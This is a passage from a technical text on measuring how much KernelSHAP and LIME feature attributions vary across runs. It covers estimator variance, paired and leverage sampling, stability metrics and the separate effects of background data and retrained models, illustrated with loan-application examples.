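Here mᵢ is the average of v(S) − v(∅) over coalitions that contain feature i, m̄ is the mean of these averages over the features, and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d−1). Each feature's attribution is an equal share of Δ, adjusted up or down according to how high the output is on average when that feature is present.

For the loan applicant, the six partial coalitions have equal weights. The average output is 13.33 for coalitions that include payment history, −2.67 for those with savings and −9.33 for those with loan size. Their mean, m̄, is 0.44. Payment history gets 5/3 + 1.5 × (13.33 − 0.44), or 21 points, as before.

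### Sampling one average or two

With many features, KernelSHAP draws n coalitions from the kernel distribution and replaces both A and b with averages over the sample. Covert and Lee also proposed unbiased KernelSHAP, which uses the exact A and samples only b. Its estimate is linear in the sampled b, so its expected value equals the Shapley value.

The central limit theorem gives the unbiased version's covariance for large n:

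Cov(β) ≈ (1/n) C Σ Cᵀ, with Σ = Cov(z v(z)) and C = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹**11**ᵀA⁻¹ / (**1**ᵀA⁻¹**1**)

As with LIME, the variance falls as one over n.

Using the known matrix A instead of estimating it from the samples usually makes the noise much worse. Suppose that an additive model has two features, and that the first always adds 10 points and the second always adds 4. Ten draws might include the first feature alone six times and the second alone four times, which makes the sampled b (6, 1.6). The exact A is based on each feature appearing in half the draws, which leads to estimates of 11.4 and 2.6. The sampled A contains the actual shares, 0.6 and 0.4, so the original KernelSHAP divides 6 by 0.6 and 1.6 by 0.4 and gets the correct values, 10 and 4.

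The same holds for any number of features. As with LIME, an additive model leaves no residuals, so the original KernelSHAP returns the correct Shapley values from any sample with enough different coalitions. A linear regression is one such model, since it stays additive when absent features are filled in from background data. *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) puts the requirement at d − 1 independent rows in the KernelSHAP regression, because the constraint on the sum determines the last coefficient. The unbiased version would still vary from run to run, because its estimates count chance imbalances in the sample as effects of the features.

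### How much of the error is variance

Covert and Lee tested both versions on one prediction from a census income dataset. They ran each estimator 250 times and compared the results with Shapley values from a much longer calculation. Almost all the error in both estimators came from variance. The original had virtually no bias and much lower variance than the unbiased version.

They repeated the comparison on 100 instances from each of three datasets, with 100 runs per instance and 256 coalitions per run. On the census data, the average variance was 0.0208 for the unbiased version and 0.0007 for the original, so about 30 times higher for the unbiased version. On German credit, the averages were 0.2561 and 0.0002.

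The measured squared bias was larger for the unbiased version, at 0.0002 on the census data and 0.0026 on German credit. Covert and Lee attribute this to estimation error. The variance of the mean of 100 runs is one hundredth of a single run's variance, or 0.0002 and 0.0026 for these two datasets. These values match the measured squared bias, so the apparent bias is just the noise left after averaging.

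Strictly speaking, the original estimator cannot be unbiased because, as Mayer and Wüthrich point out, any finite sample may contain too few different coalitions for the regression to have a unique solution. With hundreds of draws and a moderate number of features, the chance of this is too small to matter.

### Drawing coalitions in pairs

Covert and Lee's most useful change is probably paired sampling, in which KernelSHAP evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement, the set of all the other features. Every feature then appears in exactly half of the sampled coalitions. In the two-feature example, each pair contains both features once, so the imbalance that caused the unbiased version's error cannot occur.

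Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) give a more general explanation in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Any v splits into an even part, which has the same value on a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite values on the two. The Shapley value depends only on the odd part. Take a coalition S without feature i, and let T be all the features other than i that are not in S. In the even part, adding i to S changes the output by some amount, and adding i to T changes it by the opposite amount. The Shapley formula gives both changes the same weight, so they cancel. The even part still adds noise when coalitions are drawn singly, but pairing each coalition with its complement removes that noise.

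Suppose, for example, that an interaction adds 1 to the output when features 1 and 2 are both present. It then contributes 1 to the difference between a coalition's output and its complement's if both features are present, −1 if both are absent, and 0 otherwise. This contribution equals z₁ + z₂ − 1, which a linear surrogate can fit perfectly. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that paired KernelSHAP is exact for any v with no interactions among three or more features, given enough different coalitions. For 16 features, 15 suitable coalitions, their complements, and the empty and full coalitions are enough, which takes 32 evaluations of v instead of 65,536.

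Higher-order interactions leave some noise in the estimates, and it can spread to features that are not part of those interactions. Mayer and Wüthrich built a five-feature model in which the first two features interact only with each other and the other three have a complicated joint effect. With 100 paired draws, KernelSHAP estimated the first feature's Shapley value at −0.859, while the exact value was −0.815. Permutation sampling, which adds the features one at a time in a random order and then in reverse, gave the exact value after one pair of orders. However, it needs about 2d evaluations per pair for d features, while KernelSHAP needs two. In a ten-feature test, permutation sampling had lower variance per draw, but KernelSHAP had lower variance per evaluation.

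Pairing also has a cost, because n pairs need as many evaluations as 2n single draws. For the unbiased version, Covert and Lee proved that

Cov(2n single draws) − Cov(n pairs) = (1/2n) C G Cᵀ, with G = −Cov( z v(z), (**1**−z) v(**1**−z) )

If G is positive semidefinite, meaning aᵀGa ≥ 0 for every vector a, pairing cannot increase the variance of any attribution. Covert and Lee could not show that G is positive semidefinite for every v, but they showed that its diagonal entries are never negative and inferred that pairing lowers the variance of each Shapley estimate. That inference doesn't hold in general, because multiplying by C mixes the entries of G.

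Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, found the exact condition for the unbiased version. At equal cost, pairing lowers the total squared error if and only if

K · E[ v(S) · v(D∖S) ] + Σᵢ (φᵢ − Δ/d)² > 0

where K is a positive constant and D∖S is the complement of S. The condition holds for any output that never changes sign, such as a predicted probability. It can fail for outputs that are sometimes negative, such as log-odds, and in some of their experiments pairing increased the error. The worst case is a v that is entirely odd. The complement's output is then minus the one already observed, so the second evaluation adds nothing.

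Mayer and Wüthrich proved that the original KernelSHAP's estimates are approximately normal when the number of draws, n, is large, with a covariance of the same sandwich form as LIME's. In a four-feature test with 1,000 repeats, the formula matched the observed standard deviations well, even with only 256 draws. They also proved that estimates from n pairs never have a higher asymptotic variance than estimates from n single draws, but n pairs require twice as many evaluations. Their formulas imply that, for the same number of evaluations, pairing lowers the variance when the even part of the surrogate's residuals is larger than the odd part.

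In practice it usually is. Covert and Lee explained 100 instances from each of four datasets, running each estimator 100 times per instance. They then calculated how many samples each estimator would need to reach the same accuracy. The table shows these sample counts relative to the best estimator.

| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
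| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Original | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Original, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On average, pairing made the original KernelSHAP nine times faster by this measure. The paper's pseudocode counts a pair as one sample, and if the table does too, the gain per evaluation is closer to 4.5. The lower figure would fit with a later test in Musco and Witter's *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), where pairing reduced a similar estimator's squared error by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size.

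### Detecting and forecasting convergence

KernelSHAP originally gave its users no indication of how many coalitions were enough. Covert and Lee's remedy is to estimate the standard deviation of each attribution during the run and stop when

largest standard deviation < t × (largest attribution − smallest attribution)

They suggest a threshold t of 0.01, for example. For the unbiased version, the software can estimate Σ from the draws so far and apply the covariance formula. For the original version, it divides the draws into batches of m coalitions, calculates attributions separately for each batch, and computes the covariance of these attributions across batches. Multiplying that covariance by m/n gives an estimate for the full sample of n.

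This scaling assumes that the original estimator's variance also falls as 1/n. Covert and Lee could not prove this, but variance times n stayed roughly constant in their experiments, and Mayer and Wüthrich later confirmed the rate for large samples. Each batch still has to be large enough for the rate to apply.

We can use the same rate to forecast how many coalitions are needed. Suppose the attributions span 30 points and, after 500 coalitions, the largest standard deviation is 0.9 points, or 3 percent of the span. Reaching 1 percent requires a standard deviation one third as large, which takes nine times as many coalitions, or 4,500 in total. Covert and Lee compared such forecasts with the number of samples actually needed. Early forecasts were too high on average but became more accurate as sampling continued.

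A run that meets this criterion can still get the ranking wrong. With a span of 30 points and a threshold of 0.01, each attribution may have a standard deviation of almost 0.3 points, so two features whose attributions differ by 0.2 points could easily swap places. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) therefore bases its stopping rule on whether the confidence intervals of the top features overlap with those of the rest. The standard deviations also exclude any noise from the choice of background rows.

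### Choosing which coalitions to draw

The Shapley kernel gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With 16 features, about 32 percent of KernelSHAP's draws contain either one feature or all but one, although there are only 32 such coalitions. Musco and Witter argue that this weighting is a heuristic and that coalitions should instead be sampled in proportion to their leverage scores, which measure how much each row can influence a regression. They proved that a coalition's leverage score is 1/C(d, |S|). Sampling by leverage score therefore makes every coalition size equally likely and lowers the share of draws with one feature or all but one to 13 percent. The regression reweights the sampled coalitions so that it still estimates the same quantity.

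Leverage SHAP combines this distribution with paired sampling and avoids drawing the same coalition twice. The number of evaluations that guarantees a near-optimal fit grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The bound on the error in the Shapley values is proportional to how badly the best additive surrogate fits v, so a model with strong interactions still needs more samples.

Musco and Witter tested Leverage SHAP on eight datasets, using tree models whose Shapley values they could compute exactly. With ten coalitions per feature and 100 runs, its average squared error was about half that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP library. The reduction ranged from 29 percent on a health survey with 79 features to 92 percent on California housing prices, excluding one dataset so small that both methods were exact.

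Li and colleagues showed that a compromise between the two distributions, with the probability of size s proportional to 1/√(s(d−s)), minimises their worst-case bound for the unbiased estimator. Their method, Adalina, also subtracts the running average of v from each output before computing the attributions, because a constant added to v doesn't change the Shapley values but does add noise to the unbiased estimator. For Shapley values, a version of unbiased KernelSHAP that subtracts a multiple of the coalition's size was sometimes much more accurate than Adalina. This is consistent with the additive example, since an estimator that accounts for more of v exactly leaves less of it to generate noise.

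Several recent estimators extend this by fitting a richer surrogate and returning its exact Shapley values. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds interaction terms to the regression. A feature's Shapley value is then its own coefficient plus an equal share of the coefficient of every interaction it belongs to. The paper proves that paired KernelSHAP already gives the same Shapley values as a paired regression with all two-feature interactions, so the estimates improve only once three-feature terms are added. With 30 features, including all of those terms would bring the regression to 4,525 coefficients, and fitting it would take more coalitions than that.

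OddSHAP, a method from Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, fits boosted trees to the sampled outputs, picks out the odd-order interactions that seem strongest, and runs the regression on only those. The table shows mean squared errors, in units of 10⁻⁵, with a budget of roughly 100 coalitions per feature. RegressionMSR, an earlier method, fits boosted trees and then corrects for their errors.

| Task | Features | Leverage SHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
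|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (language model) | 14 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Images (vision transformer) | 16 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Cancer diagnosis (boosted trees) | 30 | 3.2 | 30 | 0.42 |
| Health survey (boosted trees) | 79 | 62 | 24 | 5.8 |

OddSHAP's advantage over Leverage SHAP is largest when the black-box model consists of boosted trees, perhaps because OddSHAP's own trees can then find the important interactions more easily. On the two neural networks, it reduced the squared error only two- or threefold. With fewer than ten coalitions per feature, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the trees' Shapley values, and its advantage largely disappears. Even a tenfold reduction in squared error makes the typical error only about three times smaller.

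### When the coalition noise disappears

With eight features there are only 256 coalitions. If the budget allows all of them, KernelSHAP can evaluate each one once and solve the full regression, which gives the exact Shapley values for the chosen background data. Two runs with the same background rows and a deterministic model then agree apart from rounding.

A budget of 256 is enough only if the software also avoids repeats. If KernelSHAP draws 256 coalitions of eight features with replacement, any given coalition of four features has about a 70 percent chance of never appearing. Musco and Witter's results on the iris data, which has four features and so 16 coalitions, show the effect of repeats. With a budget of 40, plain KernelSHAP with replacement had an average squared error of 3.3 percent of the sum of the squared Shapley values. The SHAP library's version and Leverage SHAP both had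 median errors of about 2 × 10⁻¹³, which is rounding error.

The SHAP library avoids repeats by evaluating every coalition of a given size whenever the budget allows. This helps even when the budget is far too small to evaluate every coalition of every size. With 16 features, the coalitions that contain one or two features, or all but one or two, number only 272 but carry 49 percent of the kernel's total weight. Once the software has evaluated these, randomness comes only from sampling the middle sizes.

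A variance estimate for such a run must account for the finite number of coalitions. In simple random sampling without replacement, the variance is about half what the usual formula gives when half of the coalitions have been evaluated, and zero when all of them have. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) develops bootstrap methods, which estimate variance by resampling the evaluated coalitions, for this situation.

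The computation needed for full enumeration grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features need 1,024 coalitions and 20 need about a million, and each coalition requires one model evaluation per background row. An analyst who is unsure whether the software has enumerated every coalition can run it twice with different seeds and the same background rows. If the attributions differ by more than rounding error, the software still drew some of the coalitions at random.

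## Measuring the spread across runs

Two runs can show that an explainer is noisy, but measuring how noisy it is takes more runs. An analyst therefore runs the explainer R times on the same instance and summarises how the results vary. The summary can describe the attributions, the list of leading features or the whole ranking, and these options can give very different impressions of the same runs.

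The table shows the attributions, in percentage points, from five invented LIME runs on one refused loan application. The values for loan duration and credit history come from the earlier five-run example.

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 21 | 19 | 20 | 22 | 18 | 20 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Loan duration | 12 | 8 | 16 | 10 | 14 | 12 | 3.2 | 3 |
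| Credit history | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| Loan amount | 9 | 10 | 7 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 2.1 | 2 |
| Age | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 0 |

### Spread of the attributions

The standard deviation of each feature's attribution is the most direct summary, but it does not show how the attributions move together. In the table, the attribution for loan amount tends to fall when the one for loan duration rises. The difference between them therefore has a standard deviation of 5.0 points, compared with √(10 + 4.5), or 3.8, if they varied independently. An analyst who wants to know whether duration outranks amount should calculate the difference in each run and take the standard deviation of those differences. This also applies to KernelSHAP, because its attributions must add up to a fixed total for given background data, so an error in one feature's attribution must be offset by errors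 in others.

A standard deviation can also hide a lopsided distribution. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on the application of Alice, the rejected applicant described earlier. The attribution for her existing credit lines ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, with a median of 0.004. The feature therefore received almost no attribution in at least three runs, but ranked second in another.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) summarises all the features in one number:

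ICC = σ²(between features) / ( σ²(between features) + σ²(within features) )

The within-feature variance is the noise between runs. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses the ICC to check automated scores for language-model features, and generally interprets 0.75 or more as good. In the loan example, the between-feature variance is about 41 and the within-feature variance is 3.5, so the ICC is 0.92. The ICC is high mainly because savings is far above the other features and age is far below them. For the three features in between, whose order changes between runs, the ICC is only 0.22.

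In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) use the weighted ridge regression formula to put a 95 percent confidence interval around every coefficient in each run. Their coefficient stability index is the share of run pairs whose intervals for a feature overlap, averaged over the features and scaled from 0 to 100.

Intervals from different runs can overlap even when the coefficients are far apart, because noisier runs have wider intervals, so a high overlap index does not show that the coefficients are close. If the intervals have the right width, those from two runs overlap more than 99 percent of the time, however large the noise is. A low index therefore mainly shows that the standard errors calculated within a run understate the variation between runs, as can happen when a narrow kernel leaves few effective perturbations.

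### Lists of leading features

Many users look only at the top few features, so the spread can be measured by selection frequency, the share of runs in which a feature makes the top k. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) applies this measure to circuits, parts of a neural network identified as responsible for a behaviour. The researchers repeated the search for each circuit with different seeds, counted how often each connection appeared, and called the connections found in every run "core edges".

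For Alice, savings, checking account, credit amount and credit history were each in the top three in three of the five runs, loan duration in two and existing credit lines in one. The median applicant in the same data had three features that were in the top three in at least four runs. Alice had none, so her explanation was unusually unstable.

Selection frequencies do not show which features replace one another. In the loan example, the top three always contains either loan duration or loan amount, never both. Comparing the lists in pairs shows more of this. Five runs make ten pairs. Four pairs have identical top-three lists, with a Jaccard index of 1. The other six share two features out of four distinct ones, for an index of 0.5. The average is 0.7.

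Visani and colleagues' variables stability index divides the number of shared features by the length of the list instead, so a pair that shares two of three features scores 0.67. The index for the five runs is 80 out of 100. A catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, includes a stricter measure, the fraction of runs that give identical explanations. No two runs in the table have identical attributions.

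Even random lists overlap. For lists of k features out of N, van der Ben and colleagues take the Jaccard index expected by chance to be k/(2N − k) and divide the observed index by it to get the lift. In the example, the index expected by chance is 3/7, or 0.43, and the lift is 1.6. The formula is an approximation, and the exact average for random lists of three features out of five is 0.46, which lowers the lift to 1.5. In *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, Kuncheva also corrects for chance by rescaling the overlap so that random lists average 0 and identical lists score 1. The five runs score 0.5 on this index.

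Circuits can have a high lift even when they overlap only modestly. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) compares circuits from three seeds, using a method that trains the model further, so the seeds may affect more than the search. The median Jaccard index was 0.53 on one task, or 205 times chance, and 0.76 on another, or 45 times chance. The lift was larger on the first task only because random circuits of that size would hardly overlap at all. The index of 0.53 also partly reflects a difference in size between the circuits, since about 93 percent of the smaller circuit was typically inside the larger one.

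### Whole rankings

Kendall's W measures how well R rankings of n features agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. An analyst adds up each feature's ranks over the runs and calculates S, the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. Then

W = 12S / ( R²(n³ − n) )

In the example, the rank totals are 5 for savings, 14 for loan duration, 14 for credit history, 17 for loan amount and 25 for age. Their mean is 15, so S is 206 and W is 12 × 206 / (25 × 120), or 0.82. Savings and age contribute 200 of the 206. If we rank only the other three features, W falls to 0.12.

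W also counts a swap between two negligible features as heavily as a swap at the top of the ranking. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, add a measure based on the index of dispersion, the variance of a feature's rank divided by its mean rank. They average this index over the features, weighting each by its importance, so the result is zero when no rank changes between runs. In their worked example, two important features keep their places in all three runs, and two negligible ones swap places in one run. W would be 0.91, but their measure is only 0.005. For the five loan runs, their measure is about 0.15, most of it from loan duration.

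Rank-biased overlap compares two rankings at every depth. It calculates the share of features that the two top-one lists have in common, then the two top-two lists, and so on, and averages these shares with more weight near the top. For runs 1 and 2, the shares are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 1. With the weights that Hwang and colleagues use, the score is 0.88. This indicates less agreement than it seems to, because even two opposite rankings of five features score 0.53, since the full lists contain the same features whatever their order.

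These rankings usually sort attributions by absolute size, so none of them shows whether a feature's sign changed between runs.

### Why magnitudes and ranks disagree

If two features have attributions of 10.0 and 9.9 in one run and 9.9 and 10.0 in the next, each attribution has changed by only 1 percent, but the leading feature is different. A measure of how much each attribution changes does not detect this because it does not include the gap between features.

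Hwang and colleagues compared runs on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers with ten features. They measured the change in magnitude by the Euclidean distance between two runs' attributions, and practically none of the distances exceeded a threshold set with a random reference model. For one neural network, however, 49 percent of run pairs had different top-three lists, and 43 percent had different top features. Several of the most variable features had small average attributions, so modest changes could reorder them.

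Large changes in magnitude can also leave the ranking intact. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people. Age's share of the total attribution typically changed five times as much between two LIME runs as between two KernelSHAP runs. The median rank correlation between runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP, and the median overlap of the top three features was complete for both. Comparing only the top three would have made the two explainers look equally stable.

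Patel then replaced each person's age in the model's input with the midpoint of one of three age ranges. KernelSHAP's attribution for age typically changed by 59 times its usual difference between runs, but the median overlap of the top three features was still complete. An analyst should therefore choose a measure that matches how people will use the explanation. Overlap suits a refusal letter that lists three reasons, but a claim that age mattered twice as much as occupation depends on the stability of the attributions' magnitudes.

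### Attributions as distributions

Conti and colleagues combine the gap and the noise in one measure. They run an explainer many times on an instance, fit a smooth density curve to each feature's attributions, and rank the features by their means. They then measure how far two features' curves p and q overlap:

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The distance is 0 when the curves coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. An explanation's k-stability is the largest k for which the distances among its top k features are all at least 0.9.

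If two normal curves have the same standard deviation σ and means Δ apart, the distance between them is d = 2 − 1/Φ(Δ/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of 0.9 therefore requires means about 2.7 standard deviations apart. Even at that distance, about 3 percent of single runs would put the two attributions in the wrong order if they vary independently.

A k-stability of 3 means that the order of the top three features is fairly reliable. It doesn't guarantee that the same three features will be the top three in every run, because the third may overlap with the fourth. Conti and colleagues therefore also test whether every feature in a group is separate from every feature outside it. With LIME on customer-churn data, the top six features passed in about 60 percent of instances, and the top four in only about 30 percent.

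The main experiment used four datasets, on diabetes, heart disease, mobile phones and customer churn. The explainers were LIME, SHAP, DiCE and a baseline that returns random attributions. DiCE looks for altered copies of the instance that receive a different prediction, and features that change more often in these copies count as more important. Conti and colleagues ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 instances per dataset. The table, calculated from their results for a random forest, shows how often one explainer had a strictly higher k-stability than another.

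| Result | Churn | Diabetes | Heart disease | Mobile phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP higher than LIME | 100% | 100% | 64% | 84% |
| LIME higher than SHAP | 0% | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| LIME higher than DiCE | 80% | 70% | 68% | 82% |
| DiCE higher than random | 4% | 66% | 36% | 18% |

SHAP also outperformed LIME, and LIME outperformed DiCE, on a support vector machine, a decision tree and a logistic regression. On the random forest, DiCE never did worse than the random baseline, but it tied with the baseline in 96 percent of instances on the churn data.

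SHAP scored perfectly on churn and diabetes, the two datasets on which its attributions were practically identical in every run. Conti and colleagues attribute this to the large sample size. The diabetes data have only eight features, so a large sample can cover every coalition. LIME got the same number of samples but cannot exhaust its practically unlimited set of perturbations. The paper also mentions using the same background dataset for consistency, so the runs probably did not redraw the background rows. If so, SHAP had almost no randomness left, and its perfect score shows only that repeating the same calculation gives the same result.

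Hwang and colleagues' results suggest how much the choice of background rows matters. They also evaluated all 256 coalitions on an eight-feature diabetes dataset, but drew 100 new background rows for each run. With a neural network as the black-box model, the top-ranked feature changed at least once in five runs for 11 percent of the test instances. SHAP's lead over LIME on the heart-disease and mobile-phone data is better evidence that it was less noisy at these settings, because its attributions did vary there.

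Low k-stability can come from the model rather than the explainer. Conti and colleagues built synthetic data with known feature importances, trained a random forest on it and explained it with LIME. K-stability fell as they set the importances closer together. An explainer that correctly reports two features as nearly equal in importance will have low k-stability unless its noise is very small.

The distance can also be high when the order is unreliable. In the loan example, credit history is 11 in every run, so its curve is a narrow spike, while loan duration's curve is low and wide. The curves barely overlap, so the distance is close to 1, even though loan duration was above credit history in three runs and below it in two. Conti and colleagues acknowledge this problem in an appendix, where they show that two features with the same mean can have a distance near 1 if one is much noisier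 than the other. Counting how often one feature outranks the other would avoid this problem.

They also tested how many runs their method needs. The distances between neighbouring features changed little with the number of runs for LIME, SHAP and DiCE, although five runs seemed to overestimate them on the mobile-phone data. The random baseline needed more runs, probably because the averages of a few runs differ by chance, which makes features look separate when they are not.

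Conti and colleagues conclude that a small number of runs gives reliable estimates. That seems right for comparing explainers over a dataset, since their figures are averages over 50 instances and much of the error in individual instances cancels out. Their result does not show that five runs are enough to judge a single explanation.

### How precisely R runs measure the spread

The standard deviation across R runs is itself an estimate, with a relative error of about 1/√(2(R − 1)) when the attributions are roughly normal. The table also shows how common an outcome could be without appearing in any of the runs.

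| Runs | Relative error of the standard deviation | Highest plausible frequency of an unseen outcome | Pairs of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 45% | 10 |
| 10 | 24% | 26% | 45 |
| 50 | 10% | 6% | 1,225 |

The standard deviation of 3.2 points for loan duration comes from five runs, and its 95 percent confidence interval is 1.9 to 9.1. Fifty runs with the same standard deviation would narrow the interval to 2.6 to 3.9. If an analyst runs two explainers five times each on one instance, one standard deviation must be about three times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level.

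The third column is a 95 percent upper bound. An outcome with probability p fails to appear in any of five independent runs with probability (1 − p)⁵, which drops below 5 percent only when p is above 0.45. So a feature that never made the top three in five runs might still make it in almost half of all runs.

The attributions often show how likely a feature is to reach the top three when the counts are inconclusive. In the loan example, age never reached the top three. Its attribution would have had to rise from about 2 points to at least 10, more than ten of its standard deviations. Even allowing for the uncertainty in that standard deviation, age is very unlikely to reach the top three unless its attributions have a long tail like those for Alice's existing credit lines.

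Pairwise measures can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Five runs give ten pairs, but each run belongs to four of them, so one odd run can produce four disagreements. If an explainer gives one list in 90 percent of runs and another in 10 percent, two runs agree 82 percent of the time. The observed share of agreeing pairs would have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points if the ten pairs were independent, but it has one of 22 points because the pairs share runs.

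Hwang and colleagues note that their ten pairs per instance are not independent. To calculate confidence intervals for averages over many people, Patel kept all of a person's repeats together when resampling, so that they were not counted as separate evidence.

### Stable but wrong

A program that does not use the model and always returns 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 is perfectly stable by every measure of agreement here. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that an explainer can get the highest possible k-stability by returning arbitrary constants.

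Real explainers can be stable but wrong too, as LIME was in Zhang and colleagues' synthetic test. Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background rows with a K-means summary, which greatly reduced the variation between runs. For a decision tree on the 45,000 borrowers, however, the top three under the summary differed from the top three with the full training data as background in 89 percent of comparisons, compared with 6 percent for randomly drawn rows. The summary had changed the quantity being estimated, so the runs agreed with each other but were estimating the wrong quantity.

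BayLIME, a method by Zhao and colleagues, stabilises LIME by combining each new estimate with prior knowledge, such as the average explanation of similar instances. The prior is the same in every run, so giving it more weight makes the runs agree more. In 200 repeated explanations of house-price predictions, W was higher when the prior had more weight. A bad prior would also have raised W, and Zhao and colleagues discuss the worry that the explanations could then be "consistently and robustly bad". They answer that a prior is evidence, which users should discard only if they have reason to distrust it.

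The BayLIME paper tested faithfulness separately, using image classifiers with planted triggers, which are small patterns that cause a particular misclassification. This meant that the part of each picture that mattered was already known. The overlap between the explanation and the trigger rose from 0.385 with LIME to 0.406 with BayLIME for one classifier, and from 0.599 to 0.637 for another. These gains are modest, but unlike a higher W, they are evidence of faithfulness.

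Stability is still worth measuring because a noisy explanation cannot be dependably accurate. The average squared error of a single run is its variance plus its squared bias. A large variance therefore means that a typical run is far from the target quantity, and a user who sees only one run should not rely on it. A small variance does not rule out a large bias. Van der Ben and colleagues similarly call consistency a precondition for claiming that a score is valid.

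An explainer with a large variance can still be useful if its runs scatter around the right answer, because their average can be accurate even when no single run is.

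## Background data, retrained models and resampled inputs

An average over many runs approaches the intended value only if every run estimates the same quantity. Changing the background rows, retraining the black-box model or drawing a new sample of inputs can each change that quantity. Extra perturbations make each run's estimate more precise, but they do not reduce the differences between the quantities being estimated.

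### Noise or a different question

A linear model is a simple example because KernelSHAP has no coalition noise on it. The Shapley value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − b̄ᵢ), where βᵢ is the model's coefficient, xᵢ is the applicant's value and b̄ᵢ is the feature's average over the background rows. If each month of loan duration adds 0.5 points to the predicted risk and the background loans average 21 months, duration gets 13.5 points for an applicant who wants a 48-month loan.

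If loan durations have a standard deviation of 12 months, the average of 100 random rows has a standard deviation of 1.2 months, and the attribution's standard deviation is 0.6 points. With the same rows, KernelSHAP will give 13.5 no matter how many coalitions it samples, but with new rows it might give 12.9 or 14.1. All three values are exact for the rows used to compute them.

If the analyst wants to compare the applicant with all past applicants, the 100 rows are a sample of them, and this variation is estimation error that shrinks as the sample grows. If the analyst wants to compare the applicant only with approved applicants, rows drawn from all applicants give the wrong comparison. Sampling more coalitions does not fix either problem.

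Explanations can also change when a model is retrained. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, distinguish between explaining one trained model and explaining the learner, the training procedure that could produce many models. A decision tree may give a feature zero importance because it never split on that feature, while a tree trained on a slightly different sample might use it. A bank that has to justify refusing a loan should explain the model it used, while a researcher who wants to know what drives defaults should average over many trained models.

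For the researcher, the error in a single explanation has three parts: the learner's bias, the variance between trained models, and the error from averaging over a limited number of rows. Rerunning the explainer on one model reveals only the third part.

Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, estimate the variance of an explanation averaged over k retrained models as

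(1/k + c) · s²

where s² is the variance between the models' explanations. If every model has fresh training data, c is zero. Researchers usually have only one dataset and train on overlapping parts of it, which makes the models too similar. The usual correction sets c to the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set. With 15 models, each trained on a random 80 percent of the data, c is 0.25 and the corrected standard error is about 2.2 times the uncorrected one. Training more models cannot bring the variance below 0.25s², because they all depend on the same dataset.

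Golchian and Wright also studied missing data. In their simulations, filling each gap once made the variance look too small, while analysing several copies of the dataset, each filled differently, usually gave confidence intervals with close to the intended coverage. In a test on wine-quality data, they removed 40 percent of the values and filled the gaps with averages. The model's mean squared error rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, but the importance of alcohol, one of the leading features, fell sharply.

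### Separating the sources

The formula that separated sampling from surrogate fitting in LIME is an instance of the law of total variance. The same law splits the variance of an attribution φ into a part between models and a part within them:

Var(φ) = Var( E[φ | M] ) + E[ Var(φ | M) ]

Here M is the trained model, and E[φ | M] is the average attribution over runs on that model. Applying the law again, with B for the background rows, gives

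Var(φ) = Var( E[φ | M] ) + E[ Var( E[φ | M, B] | M ) ] + E[ Var(φ | M, B) ]

These terms are, in order, the variance from retraining, from the background rows and from coalition sampling. If they equal 6, 3 and 1, sampling unlimited coalitions would reduce the total variance only from 10 to 9.

An analyst can measure the terms with a crossed design, which runs every model seed with every explainer seed. The table shows invented attributions for loan duration, in percentage points, from three models and three sets of background rows. KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition here, so coalition sampling adds no noise.

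| | Background 1 | Background 2 | Background 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| Model B | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Model C | 17 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Mean | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 |

If these nine cells are the whole population, the total variance is 13.1. Differences between the models' means account for 10.7 of it, and differences between the backgrounds' means account for 0.7. The remaining 1.8 is interaction between model and background, since moving from background 1 to background 3 raises the attribution for models A and B but lowers it for model C.

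Varying one seed at a time needs fewer runs, but it can give the wrong answer about which source of variance matters more. Suppose an analyst varies the background only for model A and the model only with background 3. The variance is 6 between backgrounds and 2.7 between models, so the background seems to matter more. Over the full table, however, the models account for 81 percent of the variance.

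If KernelSHAP samples coalitions, each combination of model and background set needs at least two runs, because a single run per combination cannot separate the interaction between model and background from the coalition sampling noise. With five models and five background sets, two runs each make 50 runs.

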